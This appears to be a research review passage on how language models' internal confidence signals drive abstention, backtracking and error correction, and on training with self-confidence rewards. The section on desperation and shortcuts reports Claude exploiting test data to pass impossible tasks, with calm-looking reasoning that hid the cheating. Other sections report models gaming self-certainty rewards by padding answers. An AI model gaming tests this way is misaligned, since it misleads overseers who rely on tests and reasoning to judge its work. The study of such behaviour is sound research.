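Steering tests more directly whether a model uses the information a probe reads. In *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?*, the researchers steered a model along the directions their probe associated with difficulty. The probe's reading changed as expected, but the model reasoned for about as long as before. Stronger steering might have had an effect, and a sense of difficulty could also influence decisions other than how long to reason.

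## Changing a model's confidence from inside and watching what it does

Steering a model along the direction a probe found for difficulty did not change the length of its reasoning. Steering for confidence had much larger effects in experiments published in 2026. When researchers shifted hidden states towards higher or lower confidence, models stopped reasoning sooner or answered questions they would otherwise have skipped. This is evidence for the second claim, that models act on a quality signal. It is also relevant to the fifth claim, because some of the researchers looked separately at cases where the model was wrong.

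### Answering or abstaining

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, studied the choice between answering a question and declining to answer. They took difficult factual questions from SimpleQA, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, and gave each one four answer options. The required response was a single number, so the task involved no long reasoning. The experiment had four phases.

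In the first phase, the model had to pick one of the four options. The researchers measured its confidence as the probability it gave to the chosen option, after rescaling the probabilities to match its accuracy on 1,000 other questions. Separately, they showed the model its own answer and asked it to rate its confidence on a ten-step scale. GPT-4o, the main model for most of the study, answered 63.7% of 1,000 questions correctly.

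In the second phase, the researchers repeated the questions with abstaining as a fifth option. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them did. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions and answered 69.1% of the rest correctly. Its confidence in the first phase, when it could not abstain, helped predict which questions it would skip. Ten more percentage points of confidence lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 points, and GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was 77%.

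GPT-4o might instead have been reacting to hard questions, obscure topics or certain kinds of wording. The researchers therefore added measures of all three to their statistical model, including how often GPT-4o answered each question correctly over 20 runs. The effect of confidence was about ten times as large as that of any of the other measures. Confidence was the best single predictor of GPT-4o's choice, but the choice remained hard to predict. Confidence alone scored only 0.106 on a measure of fit that runs from 0 to 1.

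The third phase, the steering experiment, required access to hidden states, so the researchers used Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They built and applied the confidence direction as follows.

1. They took questions that Gemma had answered correctly with the option to abstain available. For each one, they computed the margin between the probability of its best answer and the probability of abstaining.
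2. They selected 25 questions with high margins and 25 with low ones. Gemma's average confidence was 64% in the first group and 29% in the second.
3. They subtracted the average hidden state of the low group from that of the high group, both at the last token of the prompt.
4. On 500 other questions, they added this direction to the hidden states at one layer, or subtracted it. The added numbers had between 1.5% and 6% of the usual magnitude of a hidden state.

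Without steering, Gemma abstained on 28.2% of the questions. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. These figures are averages over layers 30 to 40 of the model's 62, where the effect was largest.

In the fourth phase, the researchers told the models to abstain whenever their confidence was below a given threshold, which they varied from 0% to 100%. Higher thresholds led to more abstentions, and GPT-4o's confidence from the first phase mattered about as much as the threshold did. The fitted model gives the threshold at which GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain, ignoring a small adjustment for difficulty:

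threshold = 1.80 × confidence − 97.6.

At 80% confidence, GPT-4o would switch from answering to abstaining at a threshold of about 46%. A model that followed the instruction exactly would have kept answering until the threshold reached 80%, so GPT-4o was much more cautious than instructed. The multiplier was 1.49 for a Qwen model, 1.05 for a DeepSeek model and 0.66 for Gemma. Gemma hardly abstained under the original wording, and the researchers had to try 20 paraphrases to find one that worked well. Confidence predicted abstention in all four models, but the decision rule varied a great deal between models and also changed with the prompt.

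### What the steering changed

A model's abstention rate could change because its confidence changes or because it requires a different level of confidence before it answers. Kumaran and colleagues used mediation analysis, which divides an effect among the intermediate steps that might have produced it. They attributed 67.1% of the effect to a shift of probability from abstaining to the real answers and 26.2% to a change in the rule that links confidence to the choice. The first share was 71.0% when they controlled for question difficulty.

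This breakdown is weaker evidence than it looks. Gemma always chose the option with the highest probability, so it abstained when abstaining was more probable than the best answer. The analysis measured the shift in confidence as the change in the gap between these two probabilities, so a large share of the effect was almost bound to pass through that gap, whatever the steering had altered earlier in the computation. The researchers had also built the direction from this gap, so the direction may represent readiness to answer as much as belief that the answer is right. The second phase does not have this problem, because it used a measure of confidence from before the model could abstain, but it establishes only a correlation.

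The more important result for the question of hidden proxies is that Gemma's hidden states contained little information about correctness. Kumaran and colleagues trained probes on the hidden state just before the answer. The probe for correctness had an AUROC of only 0.59, about the same as the model's output probabilities (0.62). GPT-4o's probabilities reached 0.90 on the questions used for rescaling, so the steering experiment used the model with a much weaker signal. The researchers then tested whether any other information about correctness in the hidden state predicted abstention after they accounted for both measures of confidence. The AUROC was 0.51, close to chance. As far as the probes could show, Gemma's choice to answer or abstain followed its confidence and did not use separate information about whether the answer was right.

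At the strongest setting towards low confidence, Gemma answered a third of the questions and was right on 59.2% of those. At the opposite setting, it answered 93% and was right on 53.7%. Abstaining thus removed right and wrong answers in nearly equal proportion, whereas a model that reliably distinguished its good answers from its bad ones would have become far more accurate when it answered so selectively. Moving from the low-confidence setting to the high-confidence one raised the share of all questions that Gemma answered wrongly from about 14% to 43%.

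The models' own ratings separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the output probabilities did, yet in all four models they helped predict abstention even after the researchers controlled for the probabilities. The models' behaviour therefore seems to depend partly on a less accurate signal even though a more accurate one is available. This is a mild version of what the fifth claim describes, although nobody identified a kind of question on which the ratings are misleading.

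A model that can't recall who won an award has little to check its answer against, so Gemma unsurprisingly had only confidence to rely on. A reasoning model can rework a calculation or test a solution, and its signal might then be based on better evidence.

### Stopping or turning back

Cheng and colleagues studied this question in long reasoning, using Olmo 3 32B Think, Qwen 3 32B and a Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. To build a confidence direction, they followed each proposed answer with an unfinished sentence that led the model to rate its confidence as a digit. They took the rating to be the average of the possible digits, weighted by the probability the model gave to each. They then split the proposals at the median rating and compared the hidden states at the end of the inserted sentence for 100 proposals on each side. Within each model, the directions they got from five different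 sets of questions were very similar.

They then removed the inserted sentence and added the direction at the last token of an ordinary answer proposal. In Olmo, this lowered the probability of a next word like "wait" or "but" by 22 percentage points on average, and subtracting the direction raised it by 36 points. The effects in the other two models were similar or larger. A direction derived from what models report about their confidence therefore also changes their behavior when nobody has asked about confidence.

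The direction might just have represented being near the end of a solution, since confidence tends to rise as a solution progresses and the high-rated proposals therefore came later on average. To test this, the researchers built another version of the direction from proposals at matching positions. This removed 83% of the difference in position but kept 89% of the effect on backtracking, so position explains little of the effect.

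The transfer does not work in reverse. In Olmo, the stopping direction, which separates final proposals from earlier ones, lowered the average rating by at most 0.5 points, compared with 3.5 points for the confidence direction. The two directions were almost perpendicular. They also make different words more likely. Olmo's confidence direction has "flawless" and "perfected" at one end and "questionable" at the other, whereas the stopping direction mainly involves connecting words such as "However" and "Therefore". The confidence direction seems to relate to evaluating the answer, and the stopping direction to the wording that comes before the model stops or changes course.

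Making the model less likely to write "wait" also didn't usually make it stop. Before steering, Olmo finished its reasoning within 128 tokens of a doubted proposal in only 3.5% of cases. Steering at that one token made "wait" and similar words 48 points less likely but raised the share of early finishes to only 14%. Adding a confident sentence to the text, such as "Therefore, my final answer is X", hardly changed the chance of such words but raised early finishes to 19%. Evidently, the written text separately influences when the model stops.

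Steering at every token after an earlier proposal had larger effects. At the best setting for each model, steering towards confidence shortened the rest of the output by an average of 1,323 tokens and reduced further answer proposals by 4.2. Steering the other way added 2,511 tokens and 4.8 proposals. Accuracy changed by less than a percentage point in most of these runs, presumably because most solutions contain only one distinct answer, so a model that checks it fewer or more times will usually still give the same one.

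### When the proposed answer is wrong

Cases where the model has a wrong answer but could still find the right one are more informative. Cheng and colleagues first measured, without steering, how far the hidden state at each proposal pointed along the confidence direction, and calculated the rank correlation between this and whether the model then stopped. In wrong solutions the correlation was 0.36 for Olmo and 0.58 for Qwen, where the highest possible value was 0.86. In correct solutions it was 0.51 and 0.70. The models' stated ratings had almost no correlation with stopping in wrong solutions (0.09 and −0.03).

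In these two models, a higher internal signal is correlated with stopping even when the answer is wrong, and asking the model for a rating would not have revealed this. The finding is the best evidence so far that a signal and a decision in reasoning models remain linked when neither matches correctness. But something else, such as having run out of other ideas, could both raise the signal and lead the model to stop.

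The researchers also tested steering on problems where a model had proposed both right and wrong answers. They let the model continue four times from each proposed answer. The table gives the share of continuations in which the model corrected a wrong answer, and the share in which it replaced a right answer with a wrong one, with its confidence steered down, left unchanged and steered up.

| Model | Wrong proposal corrected (down / none / up) | Right proposal lost (down / none / up) |
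|---|---|---|
| Olmo | 18% / 16% / 11% | 9% / 7% / 4% |
| Qwen | 18% / 16% / 15% | 13% / 12% / 12% |
| Distilled Qwen | 19% / 17% / 14% | 13% / 9% / 6% |

Higher confidence made all three models less likely to recover from a mistake, but it also made two of them less likely to revise right answers. The differences are small, and each figure comes from 40 to 68 proposals. The change in Qwen's recovery rate amounts to two continuations out of 228. The table does make clear that the steered models became more likely to keep whatever answer they had, with no sign that they became better at judging it.

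Raising confidence before a model has an answer may do more harm. When the researchers steered Olmo slightly towards confidence from the first token, its score on the 2026 AIME fell from 80.8% to 75.8%. The drop amounts to six attempts out of 120, and the 95% interval for the change runs from a loss of 13.3 points to a gain of 2.5. The evidence is stronger across all five sets of questions, with an average loss of 2.3 points and an interval that excludes zero. When the researchers waited 5,000 tokens before steering, the AIME score recovered to 79.2%. They suggest that early overconfidence makes the model continue past steps where it should have backtracked, which is plausible but untested.

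A solution can also end for reasons other than confidence. Some unsteered solutions finish with a phrase of resignation about how long the model has spent, and the model settles for an answer. A long solution to a hard problem can therefore end in a wrong answer without misplaced confidence.

### A possible link with reinforcement learning

In the distilled model, the confidence direction did not correlate with stopping, whether the solution was right or wrong. That model learned by imitation, while the training of Olmo and Qwen included RLVR. The result is consistent with reinforcement learning tying a model's decisions to its confidence, as the third claim requires.

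The comparison is only suggestive because the three models differ in their earlier training and data as well as in whether they had RLVR. The distilled model was trained to imitate a model that had been through reinforcement learning, so it might have picked up that model's habits without the mechanism behind them, or with a different one. The researchers also chose each model's direction by how well it steered, and the best direction came from AIME problems for Olmo and Qwen but from school word problems for the distilled model. Steering confidence still changed the distilled model's backtracking as strongly as it did in the others, and the unsteered signal correlated with the probability of a word like "wait", at −0.46. The missing link between confidence and stopping might come from a difference in how the distilled model ends its solutions.

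Cheng and colleagues draw no firm conclusion and propose tracking the direction throughout a single model's training. If its correlation with stopping grew while the signal's accuracy stayed the same, that would be much better evidence that RLVR had strengthened the model's reliance on it.

### Detecting and correcting errors

A model can judge an answer to be wrong after stating it. This is hard to explain, because a model that always writes its most probable answer has already given that answer its highest score. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, therefore looked for a second evaluation that the model makes after completing the answer. They compare it to recognition in human memory. People often fail to recall a name but know that the one they just said is wrong.

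Gemma 3 27B answered 7,227 trivia questions without a chain of thought and rated its confidence. The researchers then showed it each of its answers, asked whether the answer was correct, and let it answer again. Accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%. Gemma judged 98% of its correct answers to be correct, but also 68% of its wrong ones. It was much better at rejecting wrong answers that the researchers had supplied.

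The probabilities Gemma gave to the words in its wrong answers did not predict which of those answers it would reject. Its stated confidence predicted this fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.74, and a probe on the hidden state at the line break just after the answer predicted it better, at about 0.9. Gemma computes that hidden state before it processes the request to check the answer, which suggests that much of its verdict is already determined by then.

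Gemma's verdict on an answer then largely determined whether it changed that answer. It changed 97% of the wrong answers it had rejected and only 27% of those it had approved. When it did change a wrong answer, the new one was right about a third of the time, whatever the verdict had been. Its stated confidence didn't predict which changes would succeed either. The probe predicted success weakly in Gemma (AUROC 0.61) and somewhat better in a smaller Qwen model (0.77). The hidden state therefore contains a little information about whether an error is fixable, in addition to information about whether Gemma will call it an error.

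To test for cause and effect, the researchers used patching, which replaces a hidden state in one run with the hidden state from another. They first removed the answer by replacing its tokens with averages. Gemma's sensitivity, which measures how well it tells right answers from wrong ones, fell from 1.17 to 0.09, where 0 means no discrimination. Restoring the original hidden state at the line break, at a single middle layer, raised sensitivity to 0.89, so that one hidden state is evidently enough to support most of the judgement.

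But the line break's hidden state is not necessary. Replacing it with an average, while leaving the answer alone, had almost no effect, because the hidden state at the answer's last token carried much the same information. Replacing both did more damage at some layers than replacing the answer token's hidden state alone. Probes could predict the coming verdict just as well from later positions in the prompt, but restoring the hidden states there recovered none of the lost behaviour. In this model, then, a probe can find information that the behaviour does not depend on.

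Kumaran and colleagues suggest that reasoning models have learned to use the same signal at intermediate answers to decide when to backtrack. This would fit the findings on Olmo and Qwen, but nobody has yet traced the signal after an answer in one of those models and shown that it is the same signal.

### First guesses

Some backtracking seems to have a different cause. Dang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *The First Impression Problem* that reasoning models guess an answer as soon as they read a question, and check further when their reasoning conflicts with that guess. For example, when DeepSeek-R1 was asked how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry", it spelled out the word, counted three, and then expressed doubt about the result. Its immediate guess, without reasoning, was two.

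They measured the guess by making the model answer at once, 64 times per question, and recorded how far these answers were from the one it reached by reasoning. On questions where this distance was above the median, DeepSeek-R1 wrote 32% more for letter counting, 42% more for logic puzzles and 24% more for the 2024 AIME than it did on the other questions. The extra text came after the first answer, and the reasoning before it was about the same length in both groups, which is evidence against the explanation that harder questions produce both bad guesses and long solutions.

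Two experiments on a distilled 14-billion-parameter model tested the causal link. In the first, the researchers deleted the question from the model's input as soon as its reasoning produced an answer. This cut the text after the first answer by 31% to 53%, depending on the dataset. Accuracy dropped slightly on letter counting and rose on the harder tasks, from 36.7% to 46.7% on the 2025 AIME, partly because the model got stuck in endless repetition less often. But a model that can't see the question also can't check its answer against it, so these results may reflect the loss of rereading more than the influence of first guesses.

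In the second experiment, the researchers trained the model on 50 rephrasings of a statement that gave the answer to a particular counting question, and then asked it that question. Compared with training on statements about other words, training on false statements lengthened the reasoning from 356 to 455 tokens, and training on true ones shortened it from 601 to 412. Accuracy also changed, falling from 89.5% to 83.4% with the false statements and rising from 67.0% to 76.6% with the true ones.

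Agreement with a first guess works here as a kind of quality signal. Because we can describe this signal, we can predict that it will mislead on questions whose obvious answer is wrong. In the experiments it mostly wasted effort, since the model rechecked a correct count and then returned to it. The fall in accuracy suggests that it can also lead to wrong answers. If a mistake in the reasoning happens to produce the guessed answer, no conflict triggers another check, and the mistake may go uncorrected. Dang and colleagues did not test that case directly, but they found that several methods for shortening solutions left the influence of the first guess largely intact.

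### Desperation and shortcuts

The experiments so far used questions with a right answer. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) looked at programming tasks that have no honest solution. They first had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters who feel each of 171 emotions. To get a direction for each emotion, they averaged the model's hidden states over that emotion's stories, subtracted the average over all the emotions, and removed components that also varied in neutral text. They stress that these directions do not imply that the model feels anything.

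Anthropic's research summary, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), describes a task in which Claude had to sum a list of numbers within an impossibly short time limit. Activity along the "desperate" direction rose with each failed attempt and peaked when Claude considered a shortcut that exploited a regularity in the test data. The shortcut passed the tests without solving the general problem, and the activity subsided. Across similar tasks, steering towards "desperate" increased reward hacking and steering towards "calm" reduced it. The paper by Sofroniew and colleagues also reports a causal effect on reward hacking.

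Activity along the desperation direction fell when the shortcut passed the tests, so the signal followed the test results even though they were wrong about the code. If Claude relied on such a signal to decide when a problem was solved, it would treat the shortcut as a success. But calling desperation a judgement of quality would be a stretch, because the same direction became active when Claude noticed that it was using up its token allowance, which has nothing to do with whether a program is correct. The direction may be better understood as representing pressure, which affects how low a standard the model will accept. Anthropic also found that the emotion directions come from pretraining, and that later training changes when they become active.

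In some runs with more "desperate" steering, Claude cheated more often while its written reasoning stayed calm and methodical, so a reader of the reasoning would have noticed nothing wrong. Lowering "calm" instead produced obvious outbursts in capital letters.

### The limits of steering

All of these results are open to the objection that steering shows how a direction can affect the model's behaviour, but the model may not use the direction that way when it runs without steering.

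The effects of strong steering may come from hidden states that the model never produces by itself. At full strength, the single-token experiments by Cheng and colleagues added a vector as large as the average hidden state at that layer. Steering continuously towards low confidence at half that strength lowered Qwen's accuracy by 41 points, as its text broke down. The weaker settings, which preserved accuracy, are better evidence, as are the much smaller additions in the abstention experiments.

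A direction can also capture properties other than the one it is named for. Subtracting one average from another keeps every difference between the two groups, and high-confidence proposals may also be neater, shorter or better supported by the preceding text. The researchers controlled for position, but the direction may still include differences they did not think of.

Removing a signal avoids some of these difficulties but brings others. Ablating value neurons damaged reasoning so badly that the cause of the damage remains unclear, since an effect that large can come from breaking something else. Removing the signal at Gemma's line break had no effect because another token carried a copy, so a model may use a signal even when removing it from one token changes nothing.

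The case is strongest where several kinds of evidence agree. For abstention, confidence predicted the choice without any intervention, and steering confidence changed the choice. The same is true of stopping in Olmo and Qwen. Steering also worked in the distilled model, where the direction could control backtracking, but the unsteered signal was unrelated to when the model stopped. The distilled model is therefore an example of the objection.

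The experiments also don't show whether a model treats its confidence as an estimate of correctness or as a goal to pursue, because none of them raised a model's confidence in a wrong answer and then showed the model proof of the mistake.

Patching stays closer to a model's ordinary behaviour than steering does, because it uses hidden states the model produced itself. Researchers could take two attempts at the same problem that propose the same wrong answer, one that stops there and one that continues, and swap only the component of their hidden states along the confidence direction. If the first attempt then continued and the second stopped, natural variation in the signal would be enough to change whether the model stops. Cheng and colleagues leave open whether models ordinarily use the direction as much as their steering did.

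## Training a model on its own confidence

Steering changes a model's confidence only while a researcher keeps adding the direction, but training with confidence as the reward can change it permanently. Several groups have tried this since 2025, mostly to avoid needing reference answers, which are expensive to write and hard to obtain for problems that few experts can solve. These experiments are useful for studying hidden proxies because the quality signal is a known formula. The researchers keep the correct answers for testing, so they can measure when the signal diverges from correctness as training increases it.

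### Rewards without a right answer

Most of these experiments use GRPO but replace the verifier with a score computed from the model's own outputs. The table lists five such scores. At each position in a solution, p_j is the probability the model assigns to token j, and p is the probability it assigns to the token it writes. The model's vocabulary size is n.

| Reward | Score for one solution |
|---|---|
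| Self-certainty | average over positions of −(1/n) Σ log(n × p_j) |
| Token-level entropy | average over positions of Σ p_j log p_j |
| Trajectory-level entropy | average over positions of log p |
| Probability | product of p over all positions |
| Majority vote | 1 if the final answer is the most common one in the group, otherwise 0 |

Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability, and the token-level score is entropy with the sign reversed. Self-certainty measures how far the probabilities are from an even spread. With a vocabulary of only two tokens, probabilities of 90% and 10% would give a self-certainty of 0.51 and an entropy of 0.33. At 99% and 1%, self-certainty would be 1.61 and entropy 0.06. Entropy can't fall below zero, but self-certainty keeps growing as the probability of the alternatives approaches zero.

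None of these formulas uses the correct answer, so they work as rewards only to the extent that the model is already more confident in right answers than in wrong ones.

### Early gains

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, introduced Intuitor, a version of GRPO with self-certainty as its only reward. They used it to train base models, which have had only pretraining, on 7,500 MATH problems without the answers. The table compares Intuitor with ordinary GRPO on the same problems, for a 3-billion-parameter model.

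| Test | Before training | GRPO | Intuitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 67.3% | 82.6% | 79.2% |
| MATH500 | 54.4% | 63.6% | 61.2% |
| LiveCodeBench (writing programs) | 9.3% | 8.5% | 15.3% |
| CRUXEval (reasoning about code) | 23.6% | 34.1% | 41.6% |

Training on confidence alone produced most of GRPO's improvement in mathematics and did better than GRPO on code, which neither method had trained on. Not all of the improvement was better reasoning, though. A 1.5-billion-parameter model went from 0.2% to 71.1% on GSM8K, but before training it had answered chat-style prompts with repetitive nonsense. It could probably do much of the arithmetic already and learned to produce a readable answer.

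In a separate test, Zhao and colleagues computed self-certainty with a frozen copy of the starting model. Around the 100th update, the model in training began to add a second, already solved problem to the end of its answers. This raised its self-certainty score, but its solutions became much longer and its accuracy collapsed. Training stayed stable when they updated the scorer along with the model.

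An up-to-date scorer did block that trick, and they conclude that it prevents this kind of exploitation, but their other runs suggest that training is safe only within a narrow range of settings. The original recipe failed on a 7-billion-parameter model, which solved the given problem and then went on to an unrelated one. With a simpler prompt, a lower learning rate and more solutions per problem, the same model scored 75.0% on MATH500, matching GRPO. At three times that learning rate, its performance rose briefly and then declined.

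### Later losses

In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tracked similar training for 80 updates. The table gives accuracy on MATH500 under the self-certainty reward.

| Model | Start | 20 updates | 40 updates | 60 updates | 80 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 52.4% | 58.3% | 52.6% | 49.6% | 45.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 58.7% | 62.1% | 57.1% | 56.3% | 53.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 59.1% | 57.1% | 52.2% | 51.8% | 52.2% |
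| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 63.6% | 62.1% | 59.1% | 53.4% | 49.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Math | 53.2% | 63.0% | 64.6% | 65.6% | 67.0% |

Four of the five models ended below their starting accuracy, and the exception had already been trained extensively on mathematics. Zhao and colleagues had trained the first of these models for two passes through the same problems, and its accuracy stayed near its peak, so the timing of the decline depends on details of the training.

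Zhang and colleagues also separated correctness from formatting in Qwen2.5-3B's answers. Over the first 20 updates, right answers in the required format rose from 260 to 288, while right answers in any format fell from 291 to 289. The whole gain therefore came from formatting. After 40 updates, right answers in any format had fallen to 261. (The paper's text gives 235, but the breakdown in its table adds up to 261.) The chat-tuned Instruct model, which presumably already followed the format, had no early gain.

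Words such as "wait", "but" and "check" also became rarer, falling by more than a third in Qwen3-1.7B. At first this helped, because the untrained model often found the right answer and then kept re-examining it until it hit the length limit. One problem was to find the remainder when a long polynomial is divided by x² − 1. The untrained model reached −13x + 3 and checked it successfully at two points, but was still working out how to write it when it hit the limit. After 40 updates on token-level entropy, the model gave the same answer promptly. After 80, it used a valid method but added 5x + 7x − 12x − 8x − 5x to get −5x instead of −13x, and gave the wrong answer without checking.

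The same reward affected accuracy differently on easy and hard tests. For Qwen3-4B, accuracy on MATH500 rose from 59.1% to 78.8% over the 80 updates. On the 2025 AIME, it rose from 50.0% to 61.5% and then fell to 30.8%, though the AIME figures are rough because the test has few questions. Solutions were limited to 3,072 tokens on MATH500 and 20,480 on the AIME, so finishing sooner would have helped much more on MATH500.

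### Why confidence rewards sharpen

He et al. offer a general explanation, which they work out in most detail for majority voting. With a penalty for drifting from the current model, the best possible update multiplies each solution's probability by exp(reward/β), where β is the strength of the penalty, and rescales the results to add up to 1. The reward is 1 for solutions that end in the majority answer and 0 for all others, so each update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by exp(1/β). If that factor were 2, a majority answer with a 60% share would rise to 75% after one update, 86% after two and 92% after three.

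Real updates go only part of the way to this optimum. The theorem assumes that the majority answer stays the same throughout training and that every update increases its share, and concludes that the share converges to 100%. The model ends up always giving the answer it initially favoured, while solutions that lead to that answer keep their relative probabilities. Strictly, growth at every update doesn't guarantee this, because the increases could shrink too quickly for the share to reach 100%, but the experiments mostly match the prediction. He and colleagues extend the argument to the other confidence rewards and describe them all as sharpening.

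Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, calculates how strongly voting pushes a model at each level of confidence. Suppose a problem has two possible answers and the model gives the right one with probability p.

1. The model answers three times. Each answer that agrees with the majority earns a reward of 1, and any other answer earns 0.
2. A rewarded right answer pushes the log-odds of the right answer up by 1 − p. A rewarded wrong answer pushes them down by p.
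3. A right answer earns the reward unless the other two are both wrong, so its chance of reward is 1 − (1 − p)². For a wrong answer the chance is 1 − p².
4. The mean push is therefore p(1 − p)[1 − (1 − p)²] − p(1 − p)[1 − p²], which simplifies to F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1).

At p = 0.6, F is 0.24 × 0.2 = 0.048, so the right answer becomes more likely. At p = 0.4, F is −0.048, so the right answer becomes less likely at the same rate. At p = 0.5, the average push is zero, and chance determines which way the model moves. Under GRPO with three votes, F is √2 times as large at every p.

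Suppose seven problems start at p = 0.6 and three at p = 0.4, and training on one has no effect on the others. Average accuracy starts at (7 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.4) / 10 = 54%. If each problem follows its mean push, the seven rise to 100% and the three fall to 0%, so average accuracy rises to 70%. The self-assessed reward, the share of answers that agree with the majority, rises from 76% to 100%, so someone who watched only the reward would think the model had mastered all ten problems.

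The untrained model could have reached 70% by answering each problem many times and submitting the most common answer. After training, the model gives that answer in a single attempt. If the proportions were reversed, with a 0.6 chance of a correct answer on three problems and a 0.4 chance on seven, the same training would lower accuracy from 46% to 30%, while the reward would rise exactly as before.

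He et al. found much the same on real problems. They trained a separate copy of a small model on each of 25 MATH500 problems, rewarding low trajectory-level entropy. In 22 cases, the model's top answer stayed right or stayed wrong while its confidence grew. Two answers changed from wrong to right, and one changed from right to wrong. In the two cases that improved, the model's most confident solution had usually been right even though its top answer was wrong.

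### Different rewards, different failures

He and colleagues compared majority voting with ordinary training on reference answers, using a 1.7-billion-parameter base model and a larger set of about 17,000 problems. Training on the majority vote matched or beat training on reference answers early on. Later, the voting reward kept rising while accuracy fell on both the training problems and competition tests. They also varied the sampling temperature, batch size, drift penalty and number of solutions for all five rewards. Nearly every setting eventually failed, and the most stable one lasted about 1,000 updates.

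The rewards failed in different ways because of their formulas. The probability reward made solutions very short because every extra token multiplies the score by a number below 1. At 90% per token, a 10-token answer scores 0.35 and a 100-token answer scores 0.00003. The two entropy rewards use averages, and they led to repetition. Once a model has written the same phrase several times, it can predict the next copy almost perfectly, so each copy improves the average. In one of Zhao and colleagues' runs, an entropy reward left the model writing a single character over and over, whatever the question.

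Self-certainty and majority voting declined more slowly. Voting looks only at final answers, so padding and repetition can't raise its score directly.

These failures show some conditions under which confidence and correctness diverge, as the fourth claim requires, but the conditions are partly specific to each formula. A model's own quality signal might not match any of the five formulas, and it could have different weaknesses.

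### One answer for every problem

The ten-problem example doesn't explain why accuracy falls after rising. If the model just settled on its initial majority answer to each problem, accuracy would level off. The size of the training set may be part of the explanation. He et al. trained on between 32 and 16,384 problems, with 600 updates each time. Training was stable with 32 or 128 problems and collapsed with 512 or more. When they repeated the three smallest sizes with different random seeds, training never collapsed with 32 problems and always collapsed with 512.

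They chose 32 problems on which the model's majority answer was almost always wrong. Training made the model settle on those wrong answers, yet its scores on separate competition problems still improved. They suggest that a model trained on so few problems memorises a few answers and keeps its general abilities. This explains the lack of harm better than it explains the higher scores. The scores may have risen because the model learned to format its answers more clearly and hesitate less, which can happen even when every rewarded answer is wrong.

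Ding explains the effect of size by the parameters that problems share. Some changes to a network affect one problem, while others shift all its answers the same way, for example towards "yes". Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 60% on half the problems and 40% on the other half. Training pushes the two halves by 0.048 and −0.048, which cancel, so the shared preference doesn't change. If chance then raises the probabilities to 61% and 41%, the pushes become 0.052 and −0.044, and the difference moves the shared preference further towards "yes". This shift can grow until the model favours "yes" even on the problems where it had favoured "no".

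The shared preference stops growing once the model is confident enough, which with three votes means at about 79% and 21%. If the problems were at 90% and 10%, the same one-point shift would give pushes of 0.067 and −0.076, and the net push would oppose the shift. The outcome therefore depends on how quickly the shared preference grows compared with how quickly each problem moves past that boundary on its own. With N problems, each problem's own parameters receive only 1/N of the training, so they move more slowly as N grows. The shared parameters receive a contribution from every problem and don't slow down, so a larger training set gives the accidental preference more time to grow.

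The model collapses when λ²N × ln(F*/F) exceeds a threshold, about 2.6 in simulations. Here N is the number of problems, λ is how strongly the shared parameters affect each problem, F is the push at the starting confidence, and F* = 0.096 is the largest push, which occurs at the boundary. With λ = 0.1 and a starting confidence of 62%, the formula predicts collapse above about 510 problems, compared with 536 in the simulations. In a collapsing run, accuracy fell from 80% to 50% while the self-assessed reward reached 99.9%. The similarity to He and colleagues' results is a coincidence, because Ding chose λ instead of measuring it in a language model, and halving λ would roughly quadruple the number of problems needed for collapse.

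Ding also tested the mechanism in a small Transformer, the type of network used in language models. It learned to judge whether the first three of six digits had a larger sum than the last three. One version had a symmetrical design that cancelled any shift common to all inputs, and it never collapsed unless Ding added a shared shift back. This is good evidence that the mechanism operates in a real network, but the mechanism predicted individual outcomes poorly. One network that should have been safe collapsed in 17 of 42 runs. Rewarding the network for keeping the two answers balanced stopped it from collapsing to a single answer, but accuracy still fell to chance because the network settled on a pattern that was balanced but unrelated to the task.

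Ding did not test a pretrained language model, and mathematics problems usually have many possible answers. In real networks, greater confidence on one problem also strengthens the model's existing preferences on others. If this protective effect is strong enough, adding problems need not cause collapse.

### The collapse step

He et al. use the failure to assess the starting model. They train it with majority voting and record the update at which fewer than 1% of the self-assigned rewards agree with the true ones. By then, almost all the answers the model gives full reward are wrong. A model that starts out more confident in correct answers should take longer to reach this point.

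For seven models from three families, this collapse step ranged from 14 to 195 updates. Models that collapsed later also gained more from ordinary RLVR, and measuring the collapse step used 5.6 times fewer tokens than running RLVR on all seven. The sample is small, and models from one family share much of their training, so the correlation may partly reflect differences between families. Still, it suggests that how much a model gains from RLVR depends partly on how well its confidence tracks correctness beforehand.

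A model's initial entropy may have opposite effects early and late in training. Zhang and colleagues found that models with higher initial entropy gained more from confidence rewards, while He and colleagues found that such models tended to collapse sooner. An uncertain model has more formatting problems and hesitation to fix, which would explain the early gain. In Ding's account, it also spends longer in the range where a shared preference can grow.

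A model can also judge its work by checking it. He and colleagues trained models on an arithmetic puzzle that required combining given numbers to reach a target. The models then checked whether their own expressions reached the target, and their verdicts set the reward. The accuracy of these rewards dipped at around 200 updates as the model began to exploit its own checking, then recovered, while true performance kept rising. The method worked much better than an entropy reward. Checking an expression is far easier than finding one, so the result may not carry over to long proofs, which are also hard to check.

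### Rewarding patterns in hidden states

In their survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) warn that feedback becomes easier to exploit as it depends less on independent evidence. Two methods from 2026 use hidden states in training but also keep the verifier.

*Right Makes Might* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) introduces Hidden-Align, which records a model's hidden state just before it writes its final answer. The method adds a small term to the training objective that makes these states more alike across verifier-approved solutions to the same problem. A 4-billion-parameter model trained with this term averaged 58.2% accuracy on eight mathematics tests, compared with 52.0% for the same training without it. Models with 1.7 and 14 billion parameters gained 3.8 and 5.4 points.

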